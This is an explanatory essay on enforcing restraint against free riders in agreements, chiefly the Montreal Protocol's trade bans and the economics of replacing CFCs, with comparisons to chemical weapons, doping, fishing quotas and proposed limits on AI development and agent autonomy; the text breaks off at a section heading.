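# Enforcing restraint on technology use against free riders: ozone, chemical weapons, doping and fishing, and what carries over to AI agents

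## The free-rider problem and the four cases

A free rider is an actor that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. Free riders are a problem for any agreement whose members give up something profitable for a benefit that outsiders also receive. When most countries stop releasing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the layer recovers over all countries, including any that still release them. The same problem arises in arms control, sport and fishing, and more recently in proposals to limit artificial intelligence. A defector is an actor that does what an agreement restrains, whether it is outside the agreement or is a member that cheats.

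### Why defecting pays

The usual model of free riding is the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that all of them dislike. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assigns numerical payoffs to the game for two rival countries, each of which can pause or continue its development of advanced AI. A country's payoff is the combined value of survival and strategic control, scaled down by the risk of catastrophe, minus the cost of its program. In each cell below, country A's payoff comes first.

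| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B holds back, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by holding back. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by holding back. So A does better by advancing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, when each could have had 2.5 if both had held back. Gan chose the figures for illustration, and the argument depends only on their order.

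Two players who expect to deal with each other for years can each hold the other to restraint by threatening to retaliate. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, doubts that this helps much with treaties among many states. The standard proofs that such threats work assume that nobody renegotiates after a defection, but governments renegotiate treaties all the time. When renegotiation is possible and there are three or more players, it may be impossible to design a treaty that sustains full cooperation.

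Restraint is easier to achieve in some rivalries. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis also analysed the contest between armed states as a "stag hunt", in which a state prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the others. The main task is then to reassure each state that the others will hold back. A treaty can sometimes move its members towards that situation, for instance by banning trade with outsiders, so that joining becomes attractive once enough others have joined.

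### Joining and complying

Enforcement has to get actors to join an agreement (participation) and then to follow it (compliance). A state that never joins, or that leaves, is a non-party; a member that breaks the rules is a violator. Finus (2004) counts both as free riding, but they call for different remedies. Everyone can see which states are outside a treaty, but a violator may look from outside like a member that complies.

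The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, had problems with both participation and compliance. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that a treaty must also require a substantial change in behaviour, because negotiators can always secure participation and compliance by asking for little. After the American refusal, Canada and Japan made their ratification conditional on generous credit for the carbon that their forests and soils absorb. This credit kept both countries in the treaty but reduced its effect. The earlier framework convention on climate change had nearly every country as a party and perfect compliance, but it did not oblige anyone to cut emissions.

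### The deterrence condition

Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice: people offend when they expect more from the offence than from using their time and resources in some other way. Carried over to agreements, the idea gives a simple condition. Defection pays when

G > p × F + B

where G is the gain from defecting, p the detection probability (the chance that others discover a given violation and trace it to the violator), F the penalty, and B any benefit of membership that the defector loses.

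If a defector gains 100, faces a 10% chance of discovery and has no membership benefit to lose, the expected penalty is a tenth of F, so F must exceed 1,000 to deter. A fine of 500 is five times the gain but still leaves the defector an expected profit of 50. If better inspection raises the chance of discovery to 50%, any penalty above 200 deters. These figures assume that the defector keeps the 100 even after discovery. If the authorities take it back, as sports bodies do with medals, the threshold at 10% detection falls to 900.

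Only the product of p and F matters to an offender who is indifferent to risk. Becker observed that, since police and courts cost money, the cheapest policy would then be to catch very few people and punish them very harshly. English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended toward this policy. But the studies of American felonies that Becker cites usually found that offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment. States that make agreements with each other have a more practical reason to care about detection, since very harsh punishments are seldom available to them.

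Gan's table fits the same condition. A country that secretly advances while its rival holds back gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, a gain of 0.7. If the rival finds out in time and resumes its own program, the cheat's payoff drops from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. Secret advance therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32% (0.7/2.2), even though about two thirds of any attempts would still succeed. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation and will not spend more than that on monitoring, so an inspection scheme good enough to deter cheating can be too expensive for countries to join. In Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start.

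Negotiators can also try to reduce the gain from defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the objection that AI agreements would be unstable because defecting brings an advantage in the race, and examines which form of agreement would give the first defector the smallest advantage.

A non-party is certain to forgo the benefits of membership, B, but a violator loses them only if it is discovered, so for violators B must also be multiplied by p. Barrett has argued that a treaty able to deter countries from staying out will also deter violations without further penalties, since the worst a member can do is behave like a non-party. This holds when violations are open but can fail when they are hidden. If membership is worth 500, no state will give it up for a gain of 100, but a member with a 10% chance of discovery risks an expected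 loss of only 50, so it will cheat.

### No police force for states

Inside a country, a court can order an offender to pay the 1,000 and send officers to collect it. No court can do this to a state that refuses. States join treaties voluntarily and can usually leave after giving notice, so a penalty harsher than the loss of membership may drive the offender out. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, cannot punish the violations it finds. It reports to the UN Security Council, which may then impose sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Any of the council's five permanent members can veto the sanctions.

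That leaves the other parties to punish violators, which usually harms them too. A country that cuts off trade with a violator hurts its own exporters, and a harsher measure hurts them more, which makes the threat less believable. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes a treaty on a shared harvest under which, after an unresolved violation, any signatory can give notice and end the whole agreement nine months later. Everyone would then return to unrestricted harvesting. This is a formidable threat, but carrying it out would also punish the countries that had complied.

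Kyoto's negotiators tried a penalty that no other country had to impose. A country that exceeded its cap by 100 tonnes had to make an extra cut of 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to consent to its cap for that period, so it could bargain for a looser one and avoid the penalty. Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute that began in 2002, when the United States put tariffs on imported steel in breach of World Trade Organization rules. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus, and President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before these took effect. Barrett argues that the threat was believable because retaliation in trade hurts only its target. Countries trying to protect a shared atmosphere have no comparable way to retaliate. Barrett infers that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve most,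 because deterring countries from defecting takes stiffer penalties when they gain more by it. Other scholars dispute whether treaties need penalties at all.

### Four regimes

The Montreal Protocol restricts the production and consumption of chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments adopted it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It now has 198 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). A country that stayed outside the treaty could have hoped to keep making CFCs and win customers from members' factories, while still benefiting from other countries' efforts to protect the ozone layer. The parties enforce the treaty collectively, through a committee that examines suspected non-compliance and makes recommendations to their regular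 meeting.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they hold. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counts 193 states that have ratified it, one that has only signed and three that have done neither. A government that defects gains a military advantage, because a hidden stock gives it a weapon that its rivals have renounced. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects declared sites and can investigate at short notice when one member accuses another. Wasil and colleagues describe it as modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

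Anti-doping rules ban listed drugs and techniques, such as steroids and blood transfusions. An athlete who dopes among clean rivals wins places, prize money and sponsors. If they all dope, the finishing order may change little, and everyone carries the medical risk. The International Olympic Committee introduced drug tests at the 1968 Games. The World Anti-Doping Agency, founded in 1999, oversees a common code that took effect in 2004, while national agencies and sports federations collect the samples and bring the cases. Athletes cannot compete without the permission of the bodies that run their sport, so those bodies can exclude an offender in a way that nobody can exclude a state.

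Fishing quotas cap how much of a stock each country, company or vessel may catch. A crew that lands more than its share sells the extra fish at once, while the damage to the breeding stock falls on the whole fleet. Countries fishing the Northwest Atlantic were dividing catch limits among themselves by the early 1970s, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required coastal states to set an allowable catch in the waters up to 200 nautical miles from their shores. Barrett writes that these zones in effect nationalised most of the world's commercial fisheries. Iceland extended its claim in stages from 3 miles to 200 between 1930 and 1975, which let it keep foreign boats out and manage its fishery better. Coastal states police their own zones. For stocks that cross boundaries or live on the high seas, groups of fishing states agree on the limits, and the state where each ship is registered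 is mainly responsible for enforcing them.

The regimes restrict a product, a weapon, a method of competing and a quantity, so their inspectors have to prove different things. A steroid in a urine sample or nerve agent in an undeclared store is good evidence of a breach by itself, but an inspector who finds a tonne of cod must add up the rest of the vessel's catch to know whether it exceeded its limit. CFCs posed the same counting problem for some years, because the Montreal Protocol lowered the permitted amounts in steps before it banned them. The regimes also differ in how much a party loses by complying. The owner of a refrigerator needs something that cools and does not care whether a neighbour's runs on CFCs. Weapons and doping are worth having largely because a rival lacks them, so a party that gives them up loses little if its rivals do the same and a great deal if one of them cheats.

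### Restraint on AI agents

A comparable agreement on AI would concern AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction at each step. It would commit deployers, the people or organisations that configure agents and set them to work, to use bounded agents, meaning agents whose goals, resources, duration or permitted actions the deployer deliberately limits, even where wider ones would earn more. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from both its capability and the range of actions its tools allow. An agent with only a calculator can run all day without supervision, while one that browses the web and executes code can be made to ask its user before every action. An agreement could limit either autonomy or the range of actions. Narrowing an agent's scope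 makes it easier to control but far less general purpose (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026), and every pause for approval takes up somebody's time. A deployer whose competitors all accept these limits could take their customers by offering an agent that handles broader tasks and does not stop to ask, and might only have to change a configuration file to do so. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes among its risks this sort of competitive pressure, which leads developers to rush out unsafe and error-prone systems. The agreement would resemble anti-doping rules because it would restrain a way of competing, and it would resemble fishing quotas wherever it capped running time or spending.

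## Trade bans on countries that stay outside the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol bars its parties from trading CFCs with countries that stay out, which gives governments a reason to join apart from protecting the ozone layer. A non-party's chemical firms would lose their customers in every member country, and its refrigerator factories would eventually lose theirs too. In the deterrence condition, avoiding this loss is part of B, the benefit of membership.

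### What Article 4 requires

The trade rules are in Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Paragraph 1 required each party to ban imports of CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from any non-party as of 1 January 1990. Paragraph 2 required a ban on exports to non-parties as of 1 January 1993. In the three years between, firms in member countries could still sell CFCs to non-parties but could not buy CFCs from them.

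An accounting rule in Article 3 also discourages exports to non-parties. The treaty caps each country's consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. Since 1993 a party may not subtract what it exports to non-parties. If it makes 100 tonnes and ships 20 of them to a non-party, its consumption under the treaty is 100 tonnes, not 80. The export ban for CFCs began on the same day as this rule, so the rule mattered mostly for chemicals whose export ban came later.

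Amendments have since added further chemicals and extended the trade bans to them, sometimes many years after the first limits on their use.

| Chemicals | Import ban by | Export ban by | Ban on products containing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons | 1990 | 1993 | Yes, for listed products |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | 1993 | 1993 | Provided for, if parties agree a list |
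| HBFCs (little-used relatives of halons) | 1995 | 1995 | Provided for, if parties agree a list |
| Methyl bromide (a pesticide) | 2000 | 2000 | No |
| Bromochloromethane | 2003 | 2003 | No |
| HCFCs (early substitutes for CFCs) | 2004 | 2004 | No |
| HFCs (later substitutes) | 2033 | 2033 | No |

Under paragraph 9, a country can be a party for one chemical and a non-party for another. A country that had ratified the original treaty but not the 1990 amendment could trade CFCs with other members, but not methyl chloroform, a solvent the amendment added to the treaty.

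Paragraphs 5 and 6 require parties to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and bar them from offering new subsidies, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports of plants and equipment that would help a non-party produce them. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals and for developing alternatives, so parties could still help non-parties give up CFCs.

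Paragraph 8 of Article 4 allows an exemption for countries that follow the treaty's rules without joining it. A meeting of the parties may allow trade with such a country if it finds that the country fully complies with the phase-out schedules and with Article 4 itself, and if the country has submitted data to prove it. To comply with Article 4, the country must also refuse to trade with other non-parties.

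### Products containing CFCs and products made with them

A ban on the chemicals alone would have been easy to avoid, because a non-party could have sold its CFCs inside refrigerators. Paragraph 3 therefore required the parties to draw up a list, by 1 January 1992, of products containing CFCs or halons, and to ban imports of those products from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect. Parties that formally objected to the list did not have to apply it. The list, which became Annex D of the treaty, includes refrigerators, air conditioners for vehicles and buildings, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards, and non-medical aerosols.

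Paragraph 4 also addressed products made with the chemicals but not containing them. Electronics firms, for example, cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent that then evaporated. The parties had until 1 January 1994 to decide whether they could ban or restrict imports of such goods. In November 1993 they concluded that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked their technical panel to keep the question under review (*Decision V/17*, on the UN Environment Programme's website). They never adopted the ban, and Barrett judges that they turned out not to need it.

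Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but they can't tell from a circuit board whether it was cleaned with them. Someone would have to inspect the factory, or trust its records, in a country that has refused to join the treaty. Barrett sees the same problem in climate policy, where it is far more serious. Two identical products from the same country can have caused very different emissions, depending for instance on how the electricity was generated, and almost every product has caused some. A trade ban on the output of AI agents that exceed an agreed limit would face the same problem, since finished software may not show how much freedom the agent that wrote it had.

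### How a trade ban creates a tipping point

The usual explanation of why the ban worked comes from a model Barrett published in 1997. In the model, the treaty bans trade with non-parties and has a minimum-participation clause, which means it takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe the result as a tipping situation, in which every remaining outsider does better by joining once membership passes a certain number.

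A simplified example with ten identical countries shows how this happens. Each country that joins the treaty bears a cost of 4 and gives all ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 1 each. Trade with each partner is worth 1 to a country. Without a trade ban, a country trades with all nine others whether or not it joins, so joining leaves it 3 worse off however many others have joined. This is the prisoners' dilemma again, because each country would gain 6 if all ten joined, but no country gains by joining on its own.

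Now suppose that parties and outsiders do not trade with each other. If k other countries are in the treaty, a country that joins receives k + 1 from the treaty, loses 4 and has k trading partners, for a total of 2k − 3. A country that stays out receives k from the treaty and trades with the other 9 − k outsiders, for a total of 9. The gain from joining is therefore 2k − 12.

| Other countries inside (k) | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Gain from joining |
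|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 9 | −12 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

The outsider's payoff stays at 9 because every country that joins gives it one unit of ozone protection and takes away one trading partner. A country does better by joining once more than six others have joined. Two outcomes are stable: nobody joins and each country gets 9, or everybody joins and each gets 15. If everybody joins, no country loses any trade, because there are no outsiders.

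The ban alone does not get the countries from 9 to 15. The first one to join would lose 12, and the sixth would still lose 2. The minimum-participation clause removes this risk. If the treaty, with its costs and its trade ban, takes effect only after eight countries have ratified, a country can ratify early without losing anything. Once the eighth has ratified, each member gets 11, more than it would get by leaving, and the remaining two gain 4 or more by joining. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, which required at least eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986.

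Barrett points out that the trade ban changes only the decision to join, and that the underlying problem of protecting the ozone layer is still a prisoners' dilemma. If the members dropped the ban, each would again gain 3 by leaving.

### Why the threat was credible

Outsiders had reason to believe that members would impose the trade ban, even though such bans usually hurt the countries that impose them too. Barrett attributes this credibility mainly to leakage, the tendency of CFC production and use to shift to non-parties as members cut their own. Firms in member countries would pay to convert their factories and then lose customers to foreign competitors that had not converted, while the ozone layer gained less than expected. An import ban prevents this, so members had a reason to apply it for their own protection, whatever its effect on outsiders.

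In 2008 Barrett added that the parties had never imposed the restrictions because the threat was enough to change behaviour. He therefore considered the ozone ban better than the World Trade Organization's penalties, which members have sometimes had to carry out.

The import ban bound all parties from 1990, when many countries were still outside the treaty. Industrialised countries took an average of 4.67 years to ratify the 1987 treaty and developing countries 6.93, according to *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023). Many countries must therefore have been subject to the ban for a time, at least formally. But no lasting group of outsiders formed, and every country is now a party to the original treaty, so its ban no longer applies to anyone.

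### South Korea and Taiwan

Accounts of the treaty often name South Korea as a country that the trade ban persuaded to join. It had growing exports of cars, refrigerators and electronics, so it had much to lose from restrictions on products containing CFCs. It joined in February 1992, after parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties but before they had to stop exporting CFCs to them or importing the listed products from them. The timing fits this explanation but does not exclude others. South Korea was also among the developing countries that the treaty allowed to delay their cuts by ten years, which made joining easier. Its decision to join therefore does not show whether the prospect of trade losses or the delay persuaded it.

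Taiwan could not join the treaty because the United Nations does not treat it as a state, but it applied the phase-out through its own regulations. Doing so could not bring it membership or its privileges, and it would have benefited from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it complied, so protecting its exports is a plausible motive. It may also have wanted to show that it was a responsible member of the international community in all but name. Even the exemption in paragraph 8 fit Taiwan awkwardly, because it is offered to a "State not party".

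### Evidence from ratification dates

Economists have tried to test the trade explanation on larger numbers of countries, with mixed results. Some of the early restraint seems to have needed no enforcement. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were entirely consistent with countries acting in their own interests. National income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the differences in how much countries cut. If rich countries would have reduced their emissions anyway, the treaty had less free riding to overcome than the prisoners' dilemma suggests.

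Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, studied the decision to ratify, using a statistical model that allows one country's choice to depend on the choices of others. They rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying. They also found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners, and concluded that most had acted without regard for what others did. The first finding is compatible with the trade ban having worked, because the ban was in the treaty from the start and may have removed the temptation to free ride before anyone could observe it. The finding about trading partners is harder to reconcile with the tipping model, in which a country's choice depends on how many of its partners have already joined.

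Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, also looked at when countries ratified, because if members draw others in, the effect should appear in the timing. A yes-or-no analysis misses this, since it treats a country that joined in 1988 like one that joined three years later. Wagner modelled ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, and earlier ratifications can speed up or delay later ones. For the Montreal Protocol, earlier ratifications sped up later ones. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on why countries ratify environmental treaties, put the effect at 12 per cent, or 208 days. Economic dependence and trade seemed to contribute most, ahead of concern for reputation and a sense of fairness.

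Barrett and Dannenberg take Wagner's result to show that the trade restriction made early joiners bring in others. The effect is more modest than this suggests, since 208 days is about seven months out of a wait of nearly five years. The result also provides little evidence about what would have happened without Article 4. A government that knew in 1987 that the ban was coming might have decided to join regardless of what its neighbours did, and its decision would then not appear as a response to theirs.

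Bellelli and colleagues describe a study by Eric Neumayer of six treaties and 175 countries, which tested whether countries that trade more are also more likely to ratify. Trade mattered only for the three treaties that restrict it, namely the Montreal Protocol, the convention on trade in endangered species and the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals. It made no significant difference for the Kyoto Protocol or the other two. This is consistent with governments joining to protect their trade, but six treaties are a small sample and differ in many ways besides their trade rules.

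Lundberg and colleagues studied regional trade agreements, some of which oblige their members to comply with the Montreal Protocol or to control ozone-depleting chemicals. The first such clauses took effect in 1994, in the North American Free Trade Agreement and an African trade agreement. Most countries had joined the original treaty by then, so the study examines ratification of the four amendments of the 1990s. For the 1990 amendment, a country's chance of ratifying in a given year was 36 to 45 per cent higher for each trade agreement it belonged to, and another 22 to 30 per cent higher for each ozone clause. The estimates for the other amendments are also positive but vary widely with the statistical method. For the 1992 amendment, the estimated effect of a clause ranges from 34 to 180 per cent. Countries that sign many trade agreements may be quicker to ratify treaties of all kinds.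 Only one of the two methods can correct for this, and only to the extent that the tendency is constant over time.

The amendments also show how slowly the trade ban could work. A country that failed to ratify one was a non-party for the chemicals it covered and faced the resulting trade restrictions, yet it took until 2012 for every country to ratify the 1990 and 1992 amendments. A small country that neither made nor exported the chemicals may have lost little by waiting.

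Trade agreements also affected countries' CFC use after they joined the ozone treaty. Lundberg and colleagues found that when countries signed a trade agreement without an ozone clause, their CFC use rose relative to the treaty's limits by about 980 tonnes, weighted by harm to the ozone layer, though on average it stayed below those limits. There was no such increase under agreements with an ozone clause, whether or not the clause was enforceable through the agreement's dispute settlement procedure.

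The prospect of punishment does not seem to keep countries from joining environmental treaties. In a comparison of 200 of them, Bellelli and colleagues report that tighter obligations reduced ratification, but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. Simulations in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024), based on four decades of ratifications, suggest that full participation can come sooner when each new member makes joining more valuable for the next. The trade ban probably made joining the ozone treaty more valuable in this way. The evidence supports the claim that the ban hastened ratification, but does not show whether the treaty would have failed without it.

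### When a ban fails or provokes retaliation

The tipping point in the ten-country example depends on the value of the trade at stake. Suppose each trading partner is worth a quarter of a unit instead of 1. A country that stays out when all nine others have joined then loses only 2.25 in trade, while joining would mean a net loss of 3. It stays out, and so does every other country. The ban can work in this example only if each trading partner is worth more than a third of a unit. Banning trade in a narrow range of goods will not deter a country that gains a great deal by defecting.

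Real countries also differ from each other. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled a climate agreement whose members threaten to stop trading with free riders. The countries fall into two groups, with different demand for fuel and different damage from climate change. Depending on the figures used, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases it would have sustained a global agreement, but the threat was not credible because members would have been better off not carrying it out. Payments among members could sometimes make it credible.

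Countries outside the treaty may also retaliate. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would tax imports from countries that did not join, and he assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg object that such a promise is not credible, because countries refrain from tariffs only when they expect others to do the same.

In the same example, the effect of a tariff depends on whether outsiders may retaliate. Suppose that members tax trade with outsiders instead of banning it, and that a tariff earns the country imposing it 0.5 and costs its target 1.5. If outsiders may not retaliate, the first country to join collects 4.5 from its tariffs on the nine others, which exceeds the net cost of 3, so joining pays even for a country that joins alone. If outsiders do retaliate, both sides of each such relationship lose 1, as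 under the trade ban, and joining again pays only when more than six others have joined. Members of a small coalition lose more from the dispute than outsiders do, because each member of a coalition of three would be in conflict with seven countries and each outsider with only three.

Barrett and Dannenberg show that when countries can retaliate, linking trade to restraint leaves them in either a prisoners' dilemma or a game with a tipping point, and makes the dilemma more likely. Even with a tipping point, staying out is the safer choice for a country unsure whether the others will join. In the ten-country example, a country that gives each of the others an even chance of joining expects 4.5 of them to join, and so expects to lose 3 by joining itself.

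They then tested the theory in a laboratory, where groups of players voted on whether to make trade cooperation depend on contributions to a public good. Under one rule, a single vote imposed this link on everybody. Under the other, the link took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted for it. Groups attempted the link more often under the single-vote rule but coordinated less successfully. The majority rule gave better results overall, especially when the gains from trade were low compared with the gains from the public good. The Montreal Protocol resembled the majority rule, since it took effect only once countries accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption had joined, so its members were never a small coalition facing a larger group of outsiders.

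### Legality under world trade rules

World trade law requires members of the World Trade Organization to treat each other's goods alike, and a ban that depends on whether the exporting country has joined a treaty treats them differently. Barrett thought it "pretty obvious" that the ozone ban violated this principle of non-discrimination, but noted that no country had complained to the organisation by the end of the 1990s. The law makes exceptions for measures that protect human health or conserve natural resources, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. The exemption in paragraph 8 would help a party defend the ban on this ground, because it makes access to trade depend on what a country does about the chemicals, whether or not it has joined.

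Barrett and Dannenberg judge that past rulings suggest the organisation would be more likely to accept trade measures agreed by many countries than those imposed by one. Barrett also warns that blunt trade restrictions in support of an agreement that outsiders consider unfair would lack legitimacy and could start a trade war. Some countries may damage a shared resource but have no interest in protecting it, and it is hard to argue that threatening them into restraint is fair. The ozone treaty did much to answer this objection by paying poorer countries for the cost of complying.

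### The ban that has yet to begin

The trade rules will be tested again with HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFCs under the treaty, and the limits began in 2019. The amendment also added HFCs to Article 4, but it postponed the trade provisions until 1 January 2033, on condition that at least 70 countries had ratified by then, which happened long ago. Until 2033, Article 4 does not prevent a party from trading HFCs with a country that has not ratified.

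The import ban on CFCs began in 1990, four years before industrialised countries had to cut their consumption to a quarter of its 1986 level and six years before they had to end it. The HFC ban begins only in 2033, by which time most industrialised countries must already have reduced their consumption to 30 per cent of the baseline. For the first fourteen years, members therefore have to restrain themselves without the protection against leakage that made the CFC ban worth applying, and an outsider faces only the prospect of losing trade at a known future date. The HFC ban will also be narrower, because Article 4 has no provision for products containing HFCs. Even after 2033, it will not stop a country outside the amendment from exporting air conditioners filled with them, although individual parties may adopt stricter rules.

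## Substitutes, few producers and payments: what made leaving CFCs cheap

The trade ban raised the cost of staying outside the ozone treaty. Giving up CFCs also turned out to be fairly cheap, which reduced G, the gain from defecting. New chemicals could do most of what CFCs did, the firms that made CFCs expected to sell the replacements, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch.

Lower costs also make a trade ban more effective. In the ten-country example, where joining cost 4, trade with each partner had to be worth more than a third of a unit for the ban to work. If substitutes cut the cost to 2, it only has to be worth more than a ninth. A country gains 1 from its own cuts, so once the cost falls below 1, it does better by giving up CFCs even if no other country does, and the treaty needs no enforcement.

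### DuPont and the other producers

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. The largest, the American company DuPont, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. Its main rivals included Allied in the United States, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. Industrialised countries consumed more than 80 per cent of all CFCs, so an agreement among a few governments, supported by a few firms, could cover most of the market.

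DuPont resisted regulation for about a decade after two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. But American consumers bought fewer aerosol sprays, and the United States banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. This left American producers with too many factories, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than ten years. In 1986 DuPont still made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States, but they brought in only 2.2 per cent of its revenue.

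The company had looked for replacements in the late 1970s and stopped around 1981. At the time, manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and customers would not pay that while CFCs remained legal. A firm that switched alone would have lost its business to competitors. A rule that bound every producer would remove this risk and create a market for the new chemicals.

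British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year, DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and in September the company announced its support for international limits. The *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986) estimated that alternatives could reach the market in volume within roughly five years if the necessary incentives existed.

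DuPont attributed its change of position to the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think that commercial interest and the threat of stricter American rules also mattered. DuPont expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. The replacements were harder to make, so there would be fewer competitors, and DuPont had the research staff to develop them and had already done some of the work. Customers could afford the increase because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of what they sold. If the refrigerant makes up 1 per cent of the price of a refrigerator, raising its price to five times the old level adds 4 per cent to the price of the refrigerator.

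DuPont wanted its competitors to face the same rules, and its support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that European producers would gain no advantage. The Europeans suspected that DuPont had already made a technical breakthrough, and at first accepted only a cap that left room for growth. In March 1988, within a week of a scientific report that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

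The new market was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Rather than wait for a replacement solvent, electronics firms began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business as a result. Congress also taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce. The shift in electronics helped the treaty, because users had found cheaper ways to stop using CFCs than the substitutes that DuPont, the largest producer, had planned to sell them.

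### What the United States expected to gain

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 dollars. It put the benefits, mostly from avoided cancers, at $3,575 billion if other countries took part and $1,373 billion if the United States cut its CFCs alone. Sunstein concludes from these figures, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, that even unilateral action was well worth the cost.

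The figures also suggest that the United States had little reason to free ride. If the benefits of American and foreign cuts can be added together, the foreign cuts were worth about $2,200 billion to the United States. It would have gained that much by staying out while the others complied, compared with $3,554 billion, after costs, by joining them. On these figures, the United States did not face a prisoners' dilemma. A small country was in a different position, because its own cuts would have done little to protect its people.

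The estimates of benefits are uncertain. They count deaths as far ahead as 2165 and give distant harms nearly as much weight as present ones. Sunstein adds that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look desirable. But even one-sixtieth of the estimated benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the cost. A separate analysis by the President's Council of Economic Advisers found lower costs and higher benefits than expected, and it settled a dispute within the Reagan administration in favour of controls.

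### Whether the substitutes already existed

Sunstein attributes American industry's change of position in 1986 to progress on safe substitutes. If firms already had substitutes, the treaty required little change from them. Dugoua (2021) tested this account in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* by counting American patents that mention any of 14 candidate substitutes. Chemists had known of such molecules for decades, but firms still had to learn how toxic they were, how to make them in bulk and how to adapt equipment to them.

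Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not rising. Dugoua compared the substitutes with 28 industrial chemicals that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. Relative to this group, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400 per cent. A second method treats the 14 substitutes as one and compares them with a weighted mix of other chemicals. It gives an increase of about 135 per cent.

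Monthly patent counts rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, and many of the firms had never patented anything on these chemicals before. If firms had finished the research earlier and kept it secret, they should have rushed to file right after the signing, before a competitor could. DuPont and Allied did file a few patents that later inventors cited heavily within weeks of the signing, so they probably had a head start on some techniques.

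Dugoua argues that the first agreement required only a 50 per cent cut by 1998 because governments asked for no more than industry thought feasible. On this account, the binding cuts forced firms to innovate, which made further cuts cheaper. Governments could then agree in 1990 and 1992 to the complete ban they had failed to negotiate in 1987.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of the treaty's text from the effects of everything else that happened after 1987, including the stronger scientific evidence of 1988, which made a complete ban more likely. Public alarm does not seem to explain the increase in patents, since they also rose for substitutes used only in industry, which consumers never see.

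### From CFCs to HCFCs, HFCs and newer refrigerants

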